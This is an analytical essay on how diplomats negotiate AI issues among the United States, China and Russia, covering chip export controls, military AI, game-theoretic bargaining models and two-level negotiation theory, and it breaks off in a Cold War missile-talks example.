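# Diplomats as Negotiators in the AI Competition with China and Russia

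## What diplomats do, and what the three powers dispute about AI

The United States, China and Russia compete to build and use artificial intelligence, and since 2023 their governments have also begun to discuss its dangers. Most of these talks have been between the United States and China. Russia is involved mainly in discussions about nuclear weapons and in the conferences where many states discuss military AI. Diplomats take part in all of these talks, but rarely alone and not always in the lead. In the current talks with China, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks most often for the American side.

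### Diplomats and their instructions

A diplomat is an official who represents a state to other states as a profession. The job includes negotiating, reporting from abroad, carrying messages and looking after citizens. Presidents, finance ministers, generals and scientists also negotiate, sometimes alongside diplomats, but their careers and training are different.

Negotiators work under instructions that set out what their government authorises them to offer, accept or refuse. Ministries usually argue these out among themselves before a delegation leaves home, and on AI the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the intelligence services and whichever department licenses chip sales may all want a say. If an American delegate has instructions to offer an emergency hotline but not to discuss chips, and the Chinese side asks for easier chip licences in return, the delegate can probe how much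 the request matters, report it to Washington and wait, but cannot make the trade. When a good bargain falls just outside the instructions, the most a negotiator can do is accept it *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval from the capital, so a fair part of any diplomat's bargaining is with their own government.

A negotiation can produce a treaty, a political commitment or a norm. A treaty binds states in international law, and most states must ratify it at home after signing. In the United States, that normally takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A political commitment is a public undertaking by governments that has no legal force, so leaders can make one quickly and their successors can drop it just as quickly. One example is the American-drafted Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023. *Challenges and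 Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, puts the number of states that had endorsed it at 55. China declined to sign. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the expectation that nobody will is a norm, although no nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans their use outright.

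Some understandings are even less formal than these. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is.) Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording.

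Official talks, or Track One, are between government representatives. Unofficial talks, or Track Two, are private meetings of experts and former officials who do not bind their governments. Unofficial talks that also include serving officials are called Track 1.5. A backchannel is a secret official line that bypasses the formal delegation. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track Two dialogues on AI between Americans and Chinese from 2022 to the spring of 2024, only two of them specifically about the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. Most participants had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military, and few came from industry.

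### What is in dispute

The dispute is really several, and they do not all call for the same kind of agreement.

The broadest question concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China have no agreed definition of one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the September 2026 talks to begin with such basic terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists two further questions: how to treat open-source models, which anyone can download, and how much access China should have to American models.

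The most concrete dispute is over chips. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised processors, and the United States limits sales to China of the best ones and of the tools that make them. Chinese officials repeatedly raise these export controls. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, by late November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and the Commerce Department had just added restrictions on renting advanced processors in data centres outside China. A bill in Congress could also oblige non-American firms, including the Dutch company ASML, to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, which summarises a newspaper report.

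Military AI ranges from software that sorts intelligence to weapons that pick their own targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless someone has defined beforehand which decisions stay with people. Neither government has said which decisions those would be. TechRadar notes that they have not settled which operations count as major, or how much human participation would be enough.

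The governments have come closest to a shared position on nuclear command, the narrowest issue. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials then urged China and Russia to do the same, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

The last issue is misuse by non-state groups. A terrorist group that used an AI model to help it make a biological weapon would endanger Americans and Chinese alike. *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), from the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, treats this shared danger as the narrow area where real convergence is possible. But the remedies lead back to the other disputes, because keeping a dangerous model from terrorists raises the question of who may publish models at all.

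### What each government wants

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI while talking with China about accidents. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan prioritizes faster innovation, domestic infrastructure and the spread of American standards. In Basu's reading (*China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026), the plan's diplomacy goes little further than countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. On cooperation with Beijing, he told reporters after the September 2026 summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent described modest aims for the dialogue in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. They are a direct line for warning of serious incidents, an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, and ways of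 keeping human judgment in command. None of these would slow American laboratories unless the testing practices became requirements.

Beijing wants a larger part in writing the rules and relief from the chip controls. Camp and Bachman find recurring themes in Chinese policy papers from 2019 to 2024: the United Nations should be the main forum, developing countries should have more of a voice, and global rules should respect each state's own system. The thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, repeats these themes and calls the UN the "main channel". Li also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Basu regards this agenda as an effort to spread state control over information, and adds that developing countries have so far not endorsed the proposed institutions. They do agree to practical cooperation, though. Asia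 Times (2026) reports AI partnerships with 28 nations at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

Beijing's aims in the bilateral talks are harder to make out. Xi told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news agency report that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays. Yet an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, criticises China for not setting out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and so leaving Washington to shape it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the Chinese government worries mainly about falling further behind, and much less about dangerous models in private hands. This is an American hawk's reading, since McGuire favours maximum pressure on China,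 but it fits the Chinese statement after the first official meeting in 2024, in which China complained of American "restrictions and pressures".

Russia's stated priority is to avoid depending on foreign AI. At a conference in Moscow in November 2025, President Putin described home-grown generative models as a matter of national sovereignty and called for a task force to speed up their use. On weapons, Russian delegates have long held that the existing laws of war cover autonomous systems, and in December 2024 Russia was one of three states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on them. AI seems to rank low in what Russia seeks from the other two powers. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* lists subjects from the three leaders' joint declaration of November 2026, including nuclear risk, fuel supplies and international courts, but not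 AI.

### How unequal the three are

The three powers do not come to these talks as equals, but the size of the American lead over China is disputed. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that some people put it at two years, but his estimate has no method behind it. Researchers at Stanford University concluded in their 2026 annual AI report, which the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy cites through CNBC, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. McGuire says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

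Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Test comparisons measure how good the best Chinese system is, but not how many such systems China can run or how soon it can train the next one. Both depend on chips, where Bessent thinks the Chinese "are probably many years behind", though he too has an interest in saying so. China's AI industry is plainly very large. Its core had passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) by December 2026, with more than 6,600 firms, according to Chinese state television figures in VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026).

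Russia is not competing at the frontier of AI. Its best-known models, from Sberbank and Yandex, serve mostly Russian users, and Western sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips. Russia's influence in talks about AI comes from its nuclear arsenal and its vote and veto in international bodies.

Governments' beliefs about the gap affect the talks, whatever its true size. A government that thinks it is behind can see a proposal for joint restraint as an attempt to freeze its rival's lead, while one that thinks it is ahead sees little reason to give anything up. Bessent has said that the United States could discuss safety with China "because we are in the lead", but Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times attributed the same talks to American fear of losing that lead.

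### Why AI is awkward to negotiate over

Arms negotiators traditionally bargained over weapons that governments owned, but private companies build the frontier AI models, and their engineers have much of the knowledge a negotiator needs. Triolo points out that a government that promises to report serious AI accidents must first get its own companies to report them. Governments can put pressure on companies. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic, an American developer, to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. But such an episode also shows that a promise to Beijing about a model may depend on a company that takes no part in the talks.

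AI models are also harder to track than missile silos, which an inspector can count. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and copying it leaves the original in place. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model for other purposes, including harmful ones, and no government can recall it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, which partly explains why American policy concentrates on them. But a customer can still rent the use of chips in another country without owning them, which is why there are new rules on overseas data centres.

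Civil and military uses also overlap. The processor that trains a shopping assistant can train a system for planning air strikes, and often the same model can do both with modest changes. Negotiators could once limit a class of missile without affecting the rest of the economy. A limit on the most capable models or the chips behind them would also affect hospitals, banks and software firms, so ministries with no interest in arms control come to care strongly about the delegation's instructions.

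AI advances quickly. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy writes of models doubling in capability every four months, though this figure is loose because it depends on what is measured. The first American-Soviet talks on strategic arms took two and a half years, from late 1969 to May 1972. An AI agreement that took as long could describe systems that are no longer used.

### The talks so far

Camp and Bachman give the dates up to 2024. The later dates come from Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

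- November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree on AI and nuclear weapons.
- May and September 2026: Trump and Xi agree to new talks; first round, then a summit in Washington.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, followed by a three-way summit with Putin.

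## Whether rivals have anything to agree on

Rivals can reach an agreement only if each side prefers it to having no agreement. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that meet this condition. If a seller will accept anything above $100 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $130, they can agree on any price in between. If the buyer will pay only $90, no price is acceptable to both. Diplomats can find agreements both sides would accept that their governments have missed, and they can sometimes create a bargaining range by adding another issue to the deal, but they cannot expect a government to sign something it thinks leaves it worse off.

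In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the source of the most widely used definition of arms control, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that military rivals have a bargaining range, even though it might seem that whatever weakens one helps the other. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces, they write that relations between potential enemies involve "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway.

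On this view, arms control is part of military strategy, and enemies can practise it without trusting each other. It need not mean fewer weapons, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, leaves open whether the level of armament falls. Two countries have less reason to fire first in a crisis if their missiles could survive a surprise attack, so both might gain from a deal that let each protect its missiles better.

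### When each side would rather race

Suppose the United States and China can each either race or hold back. Racing means training and releasing the next frontier model as fast as possible. Holding back means waiting until the model has passed agreed safety tests before releasing it. Each cell below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are illustrative.

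| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so without an agreement both race and each gets 2, even though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint lies inside the bargaining range, but each government could still gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

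Such an agreement can hold if the two governments face the same choice every year. A government that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3), but if the other races in response, the cheater loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If a government values next year's payoff at *d* times this year's, those losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain whenever *d* is above one half. So a government that cares reasonably about the future should keep the agreement, provided that the other side can detect cheating and is still able to respond. AI puts the ability to respond in doubt. If a one-year head start gave a country a lead that its rival could never close, the rival could not punish it for cheating.

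### When restraint pays anyway

Some kinds of restraint, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch, do not have this structure. A government that keeps humans in charge might get 3 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival hands the decision to a machine. A government that automates launch might get 2 and 0 in those cases, because a false alarm could then start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Keeping humans in charge is better whatever the rival does, so neither government needs a promise from the other before doing it.

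Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, argue that when Biden and Xi issued their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, neither country's policy depended on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, disagrees with them about much else but agrees that the nuclear case is a poor template. He says it is probably "a class of one" because he sees no other military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Even in the nuclear case, the payoffs are a matter of judgement, since a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see an automatic response as insurance.

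The wider understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, on human involvement in military decisions, is harder to classify. He maintained that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is plausible for the decision to start a war, but much less so once fighting has begun, when an air-defence crew that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that does not. The payoffs then look like those in the racing table again. Bessent said the understanding calls for human involvement in any military decision that AI makes and bars AI from acting autonomously in major military actions. But as long as "involved" and "major" are undefined, either military could claim to comply without giving up any speed it values.

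### McGuire's argument for pressure

McGuire wrote before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He had led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, and before that had been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His argument has three steps.

He first claims that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says American technical experts set out the risks that both countries shared and Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Singer's (2026) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account, so the facts do not seem to be in dispute. Beijing's motive is less clear. A government that raises its biggest grievance at a first meeting may have no interest in safety, or it may want concessions on that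 grievance in return for cooperating on safety.

McGuire then argues that China distrusts arms control itself. He writes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army, whom he does not name, describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, similarly observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity and is unwilling to negotiate limits while it is behind. The strategists' suspicion has some basis, since some historians now hold that American leaders of the 1960s and 1970s used arms control partly to contain threats to their country's position.

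He adds that China has never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. By his account, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons before it, but within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The change after the crisis was real, but he slightly overstates it, because both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent.

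McGuire therefore concludes that China will accept meaningful limits only if the United States first tightens its export controls and widens its lead. Beijing would then be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. It would also keep its word, he argues, because superior American models could help detect and punish cheating. He thinks Washington would be gambling if it instead loosened the controls and hoped for good faith, or waited for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing.

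### Checking his figures

McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing models, found the same gap when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. On nine sets of tasks, some of them unpublished, the model performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be about two months. Developers have an incentive to pick flattering tests and may have trained their models on published ones, so CAISI's figure deserves more weight, though the US government is also a competitor.

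The gap then appeared to shrink. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks, which are lags of about six and four months. But the gap was still large on the hardest tests, and a single figure in months doesn't reflect that variation. On a test of writing software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

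McGuire also says that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Other estimates are close. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent as many. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied on Chinese-made memory. In an earlier report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but used deliberately generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make.

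But the 2 per cent is a share of production, and Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. A House committee found that Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a November 2026 Reuters report listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, "maximum pressure" was not American policy for most of that year, and the record up to then cannot show whether such pressure works.

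McGuire's two other numbers are weaker. The claim that models double in capability every four months is loose, and the claim that tighter controls could stretch the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months is a forecast without a published calculation. The chip figures make a wider lead likely if the controls hold, but they don't establish how many months it would be.

### What a wider lead does to both sides

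Suppose McGuire is right about the controls and the American lead grows to two years. If both countries keep racing, China now gets, say, 1 instead of 2. Mutual restraint still gives it 3, so it has more to gain from an agreement, which is what McGuire is counting on.

But the same lead makes racing more attractive to the United States. If the lead raises the American payoff for racing from 2 to 2.5, Washington still prefers mutual restraint, which is worth 3. If it raises the payoff to 3.5, Washington is better off with no agreement, and the bargaining range is empty. Pressure on China therefore produces a deal only if it changes Beijing's calculation more than Washington's.

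Some American statements suggest that Washington already values its lead in AI more than any limit on the technology. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent describes the American laboratories' "substantial lead" as the country's best protection against foreign AI and calls the laboratories "our shield". A government that sees its lead as protection will not readily agree to reduce it. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" suggests the same reluctance.

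McGuire could reply that racing is dangerous for the leader too. A long lead over China does not protect the United States from a terrorist using an American model. If American leaders took that danger seriously enough, their payoff from racing would stay below 3 however far ahead they were. McGuire does say that such risks will require cooperation in the long term. But his plan depends on a future American government accepting limits when its advantage is greatest, and he says little about why it would.

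The plan is also hard to reconcile with his own account of Chinese thinking. If Beijing believes that strong states use arms control to lock in their advantages, it will see an offer made just after the United States has widened its lead as proof. China might respond by spending more on catching up. Cold War history supports both the plan and this objection. The test ban of 1963 came when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, but the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

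### Chips and linkage

When the bargaining range is empty, negotiators can sometimes create one through linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. In the last example, with racing worth 3.5 to the United States and 1 to China, mutual restraint leaves Washington 0.5 worse off and Beijing 2 better off. Both would gain if China also made a concession that was worth more than 0.5 to the United States and by which China lost less than 2. Critical minerals are an obvious candidate. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's control over these exports is also a reason to doubt McGuire's view that a China far behind in AI would have little leverage.

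The most commonly discussed linkage is chips for safety, in which Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would promise stricter safety measures. Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Caution makes practical sense because China could drop a safety promise in a day, while the chips it had received would go on working for years. An exchange in small instalments would reduce this problem but not remove it.

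Chinese officials regard the chip controls as a wrong that Washington should correct, so they see less reason to make concessions in exchange for relief. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who calls the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and says that Washington has overstretched the idea of national security. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo has also said China will talk about AI on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A Chinese negotiator with such instructions would find it hard to leave the chip controls out of talks on AI.

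It is unclear how much Beijing would now concede for access to chips. Bessent has noted "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own supply. If he is right, offering older chips would give Washington little leverage, and Beijing would be interested only in the most advanced ones, which Washington least wants to sell.

In practice, the two governments treat AI incidents and chip controls as separate subjects but have not given them separate officials or meetings. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, and that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. But according to Global Times, China's commerce ministry described the same round as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent's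 department, the Treasury, also works on chip controls. When the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

That rule is close to what McGuire had asked for. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives China-based or Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule came days before the Shenzhen summit, so it was a small test of whether pressure and talks can go together. China's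 commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But Xi still met Trump, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

The new controls did not stop the talks, which supports both McGuire and those who want to keep the two subjects separate. The controls also did not bring China closer to accepting limits, though a few days is too short to expect that. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls. If she is right, China stayed in the talks because of chips and may leave if it gets nothing in return. China has broken off talks over unrelated disputes before. Kimmel recalls that it suspended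 climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

### Parallel steps without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire has the wrong kind of talks in mind. They favor "parallel" action over any negotiation. Under this idea, which comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each government adopts safety measures because it finds them useful, whether or not the other does the same. Officials would meet regularly to compare what they know about a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had some trust.

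Singer's proposal is similar. He would start with methods for testing models for extreme risks, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. He would withhold the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge, in biology for example, that could itself increase the danger. He thinks Chinese interest in the subject has grown since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

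Parallel action is enough where restraint is in each side's interest anyway. Where each side would rather race, sharing information can still help if it changes what governments think racing is worth. Suppose both governments learn that releasing untested models carries an expected loss of 1.5 for the country that does it. In the payoff table, racing then yields 2.5 if the other side holds back, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. If the other side races, racing yields 0.5, which is still better than the 0 from holding back alone. Each government will therefore hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and diplomats have the smaller task of reassuring both sides rather than preventing betrayal. If the expected loss is above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. This is probably the best argument for modest technical talks, and it does not depend on either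 side making concessions.

The approach is weakest where one country's safety depends on the other's models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in developing software attacks, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models CAISI tested. Because Z.ai published the weights, users can also remove the safeguards the model does have. However carefully American laboratories test and restrict their own models, a criminal can still download this one. MacCarthy and Schonander support joint work on making open models safer, but they would not press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but that still leaves a serious danger that parallel action may not address.

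Despite their dispute, McGuire and his critics all want narrow talks on safety, with export controls off the agenda. They disagree about whether the talks should eventually limit what each country can build, and about whether pressure on chips is necessary for the talks to succeed or is a separate policy.

### What experienced negotiators expect

Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (whether the talks could make meaningful progress) and on value (how much progress would reduce serious risks). Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

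Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials, however, gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The unofficial-talks group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led the list:

- the risk that AI models help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
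- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Thirteen people is a very small sample. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Kimmel also recruited the participants through his professional contacts and some referrals, so they may share his outlook. The officials were all American, and their ratings of what Beijing would accept are well-informed guesses.

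The difference between the groups may still reflect their experience. The former officials had seen agreements with China fail, including the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking, which Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. Participants in unofficial talks do not have to get two governments to approve a text. The officials' experience could make them better judges of feasibility, or too quick to assume that AI talks will fail as earlier ones did.

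Their two feasible topics also fit the payoff analysis, because a country that repairs its software or keeps its nuclear forces under human control benefits whatever its rival does. Kimmel contrasts these steps with proposals for both countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He warns that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise.

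## The skills of a negotiator and the evidence that they matter

In the payoff tables above, everyone can see every number. Real negotiators have to work out what the other government would accept, and sometimes what their own would, while both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Five skills help them do it:

- Reading the other side: working out what its negotiators' instructions allow, and who at home could change those instructions.
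- Telling positions from interests: separating what a government demands (its position) from the reason it wants it (its interest).
- Ordering and packaging issues: choosing what to discuss first and what to settle together, so that each side gains on balance.
- Building support among third states: getting governments outside the talks to back a proposal, or at least not to obstruct it.
- Winning agreement at home: getting the ministries, legislators and companies that a deal depends on to accept it.

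Understanding the other side takes knowledge of its country. In *The Diplomacy Imperative*, Burns (2019), a career American diplomat who later directed the CIA, counts language skills and "a sure feel for foreign landscapes and domestic priorities" among the fundamentals of diplomacy. A diplomat with this knowledge may recognise that a refusal comes from one ministry and that another would be glad to see it overruled.

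Diplomats get from positions to interests mostly by asking questions. Freeman (2024) describes the method in *On Diplomatic Professionalism*, drawing on his career as an American ambassador. The diplomat asks how the other side sees the situation, how it expects things to develop, whether that would help or hurt it, and what it plans to do. If the two governments make the same forecast and want compatible things, they can act together or in parallel. If they want compatible things but make different forecasts, the diplomat looks for the unstated assumption behind the difference. If they agree about what will happen but not about whether it is good for them, the diplomat has to persuade the other side that their interests are compatible. Freeman also warns against treating a demand as an ultimatum when it may only be an opening bid. Understanding the interests behind China's complaints about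 chip controls matters because Beijing might want faster growth for its AI firms, better military systems or an end to what it sees as an insult, and each would call for a different American offer.

Packaging relies on linkage, but the order in which negotiators take up issues matters too. Settling an easy issue first can build confidence, but it uses up a concession they could have traded later.

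Support from third states can determine how strong a negotiator's position is. Burns recalls that American diplomats spent years assembling an international coalition and economic pressure before they negotiated directly with Iran over its nuclear programme. The resulting 2015 agreement also shows that a deal needs lasting support at home. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president. Burns, who helped negotiate the agreement, calls the withdrawal a historic mistake.

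### Two negotiations at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam built the standard theory of how domestic politics and foreign negotiation affect each other. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader who negotiates at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. A concession that makes sense at the first table may be ruinous at the second, but the leader can sign only one text, and both tables must accept it. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, the chief American trade negotiator of the late 1970s, who said he spent as long negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

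Putnam calls the set of agreements that one side's domestic groups would approve its *win-set*. He uses "ratification" for any approval a deal needs in practice, from a Senate vote to the cooperation of trade unions. This process need not be democratic, and in 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, so the bargaining range depends on politics inside each country as well as relations between them.

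Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how soon each must warn the other after discovering a serious AI accident. American agencies and companies would accept any deadline of 24 hours or longer, and their Chinese counterparts any deadline of 72 hours or shorter. Anything from 24 to 72 hours will do. If American companies now persuade Congress to insist on at least 60 hours, the remaining range is 60 to 72 hours, and any deal will be close to what the companies wanted. If Congress insists on 96 hours, there is no deal at all. (The numbers are invented.)

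A small win-set can therefore help a negotiator or wreck the negotiation. American officials have often used a small win-set to their advantage. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The other side has to judge whether such a warning is true, which is one reason it needs diplomats who understand American politics.

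Putnam also distinguishes two ways to break a promise. In *voluntary defection*, a government cheats because it benefits from cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *involuntary defection*, it meant to comply but could not get the necessary approval at home. AI makes involuntary defection likely, because a government can report only the accidents its companies tell it about. The other government might see a missed report as cheating and retaliate, ending an agreement that both still wanted. It would also have reason to be suspicious, because Putnam notes that a government can pass off deliberate cheating as a failure at home.

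Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of the package. Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. He argues that without the summit, probably none of the three would have acted on the same scale or timetable, though he concedes this is hard to establish.

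The Bonn governments were allies, and a diplomat has to use this method more carefully with a rival. A Chinese official who wants stricter testing of AI models may lose the argument in Beijing if the US government is publicly asking for the same thing.

### The walk in the woods

In 1982, two negotiators skillfully designed a missile deal but could not get either government to accept it. The dispute was over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach almost any target in Western Europe. In December 1979, NATO decided to negotiate over the SS-20s and, if that failed, to deploy new American missiles in Europe from 1983. It planned to deploy 572 missiles, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead (Congressional Research Service, 1983).

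President Reagan's opening offer, the "zero option", was to cancel the deployment if Moscow dismantled its SS-20s and older missiles of the same type. Moscow rejected it. The Soviet counter-offer would have kept the new American missiles out and counted British and French nuclear forces in the Western total.

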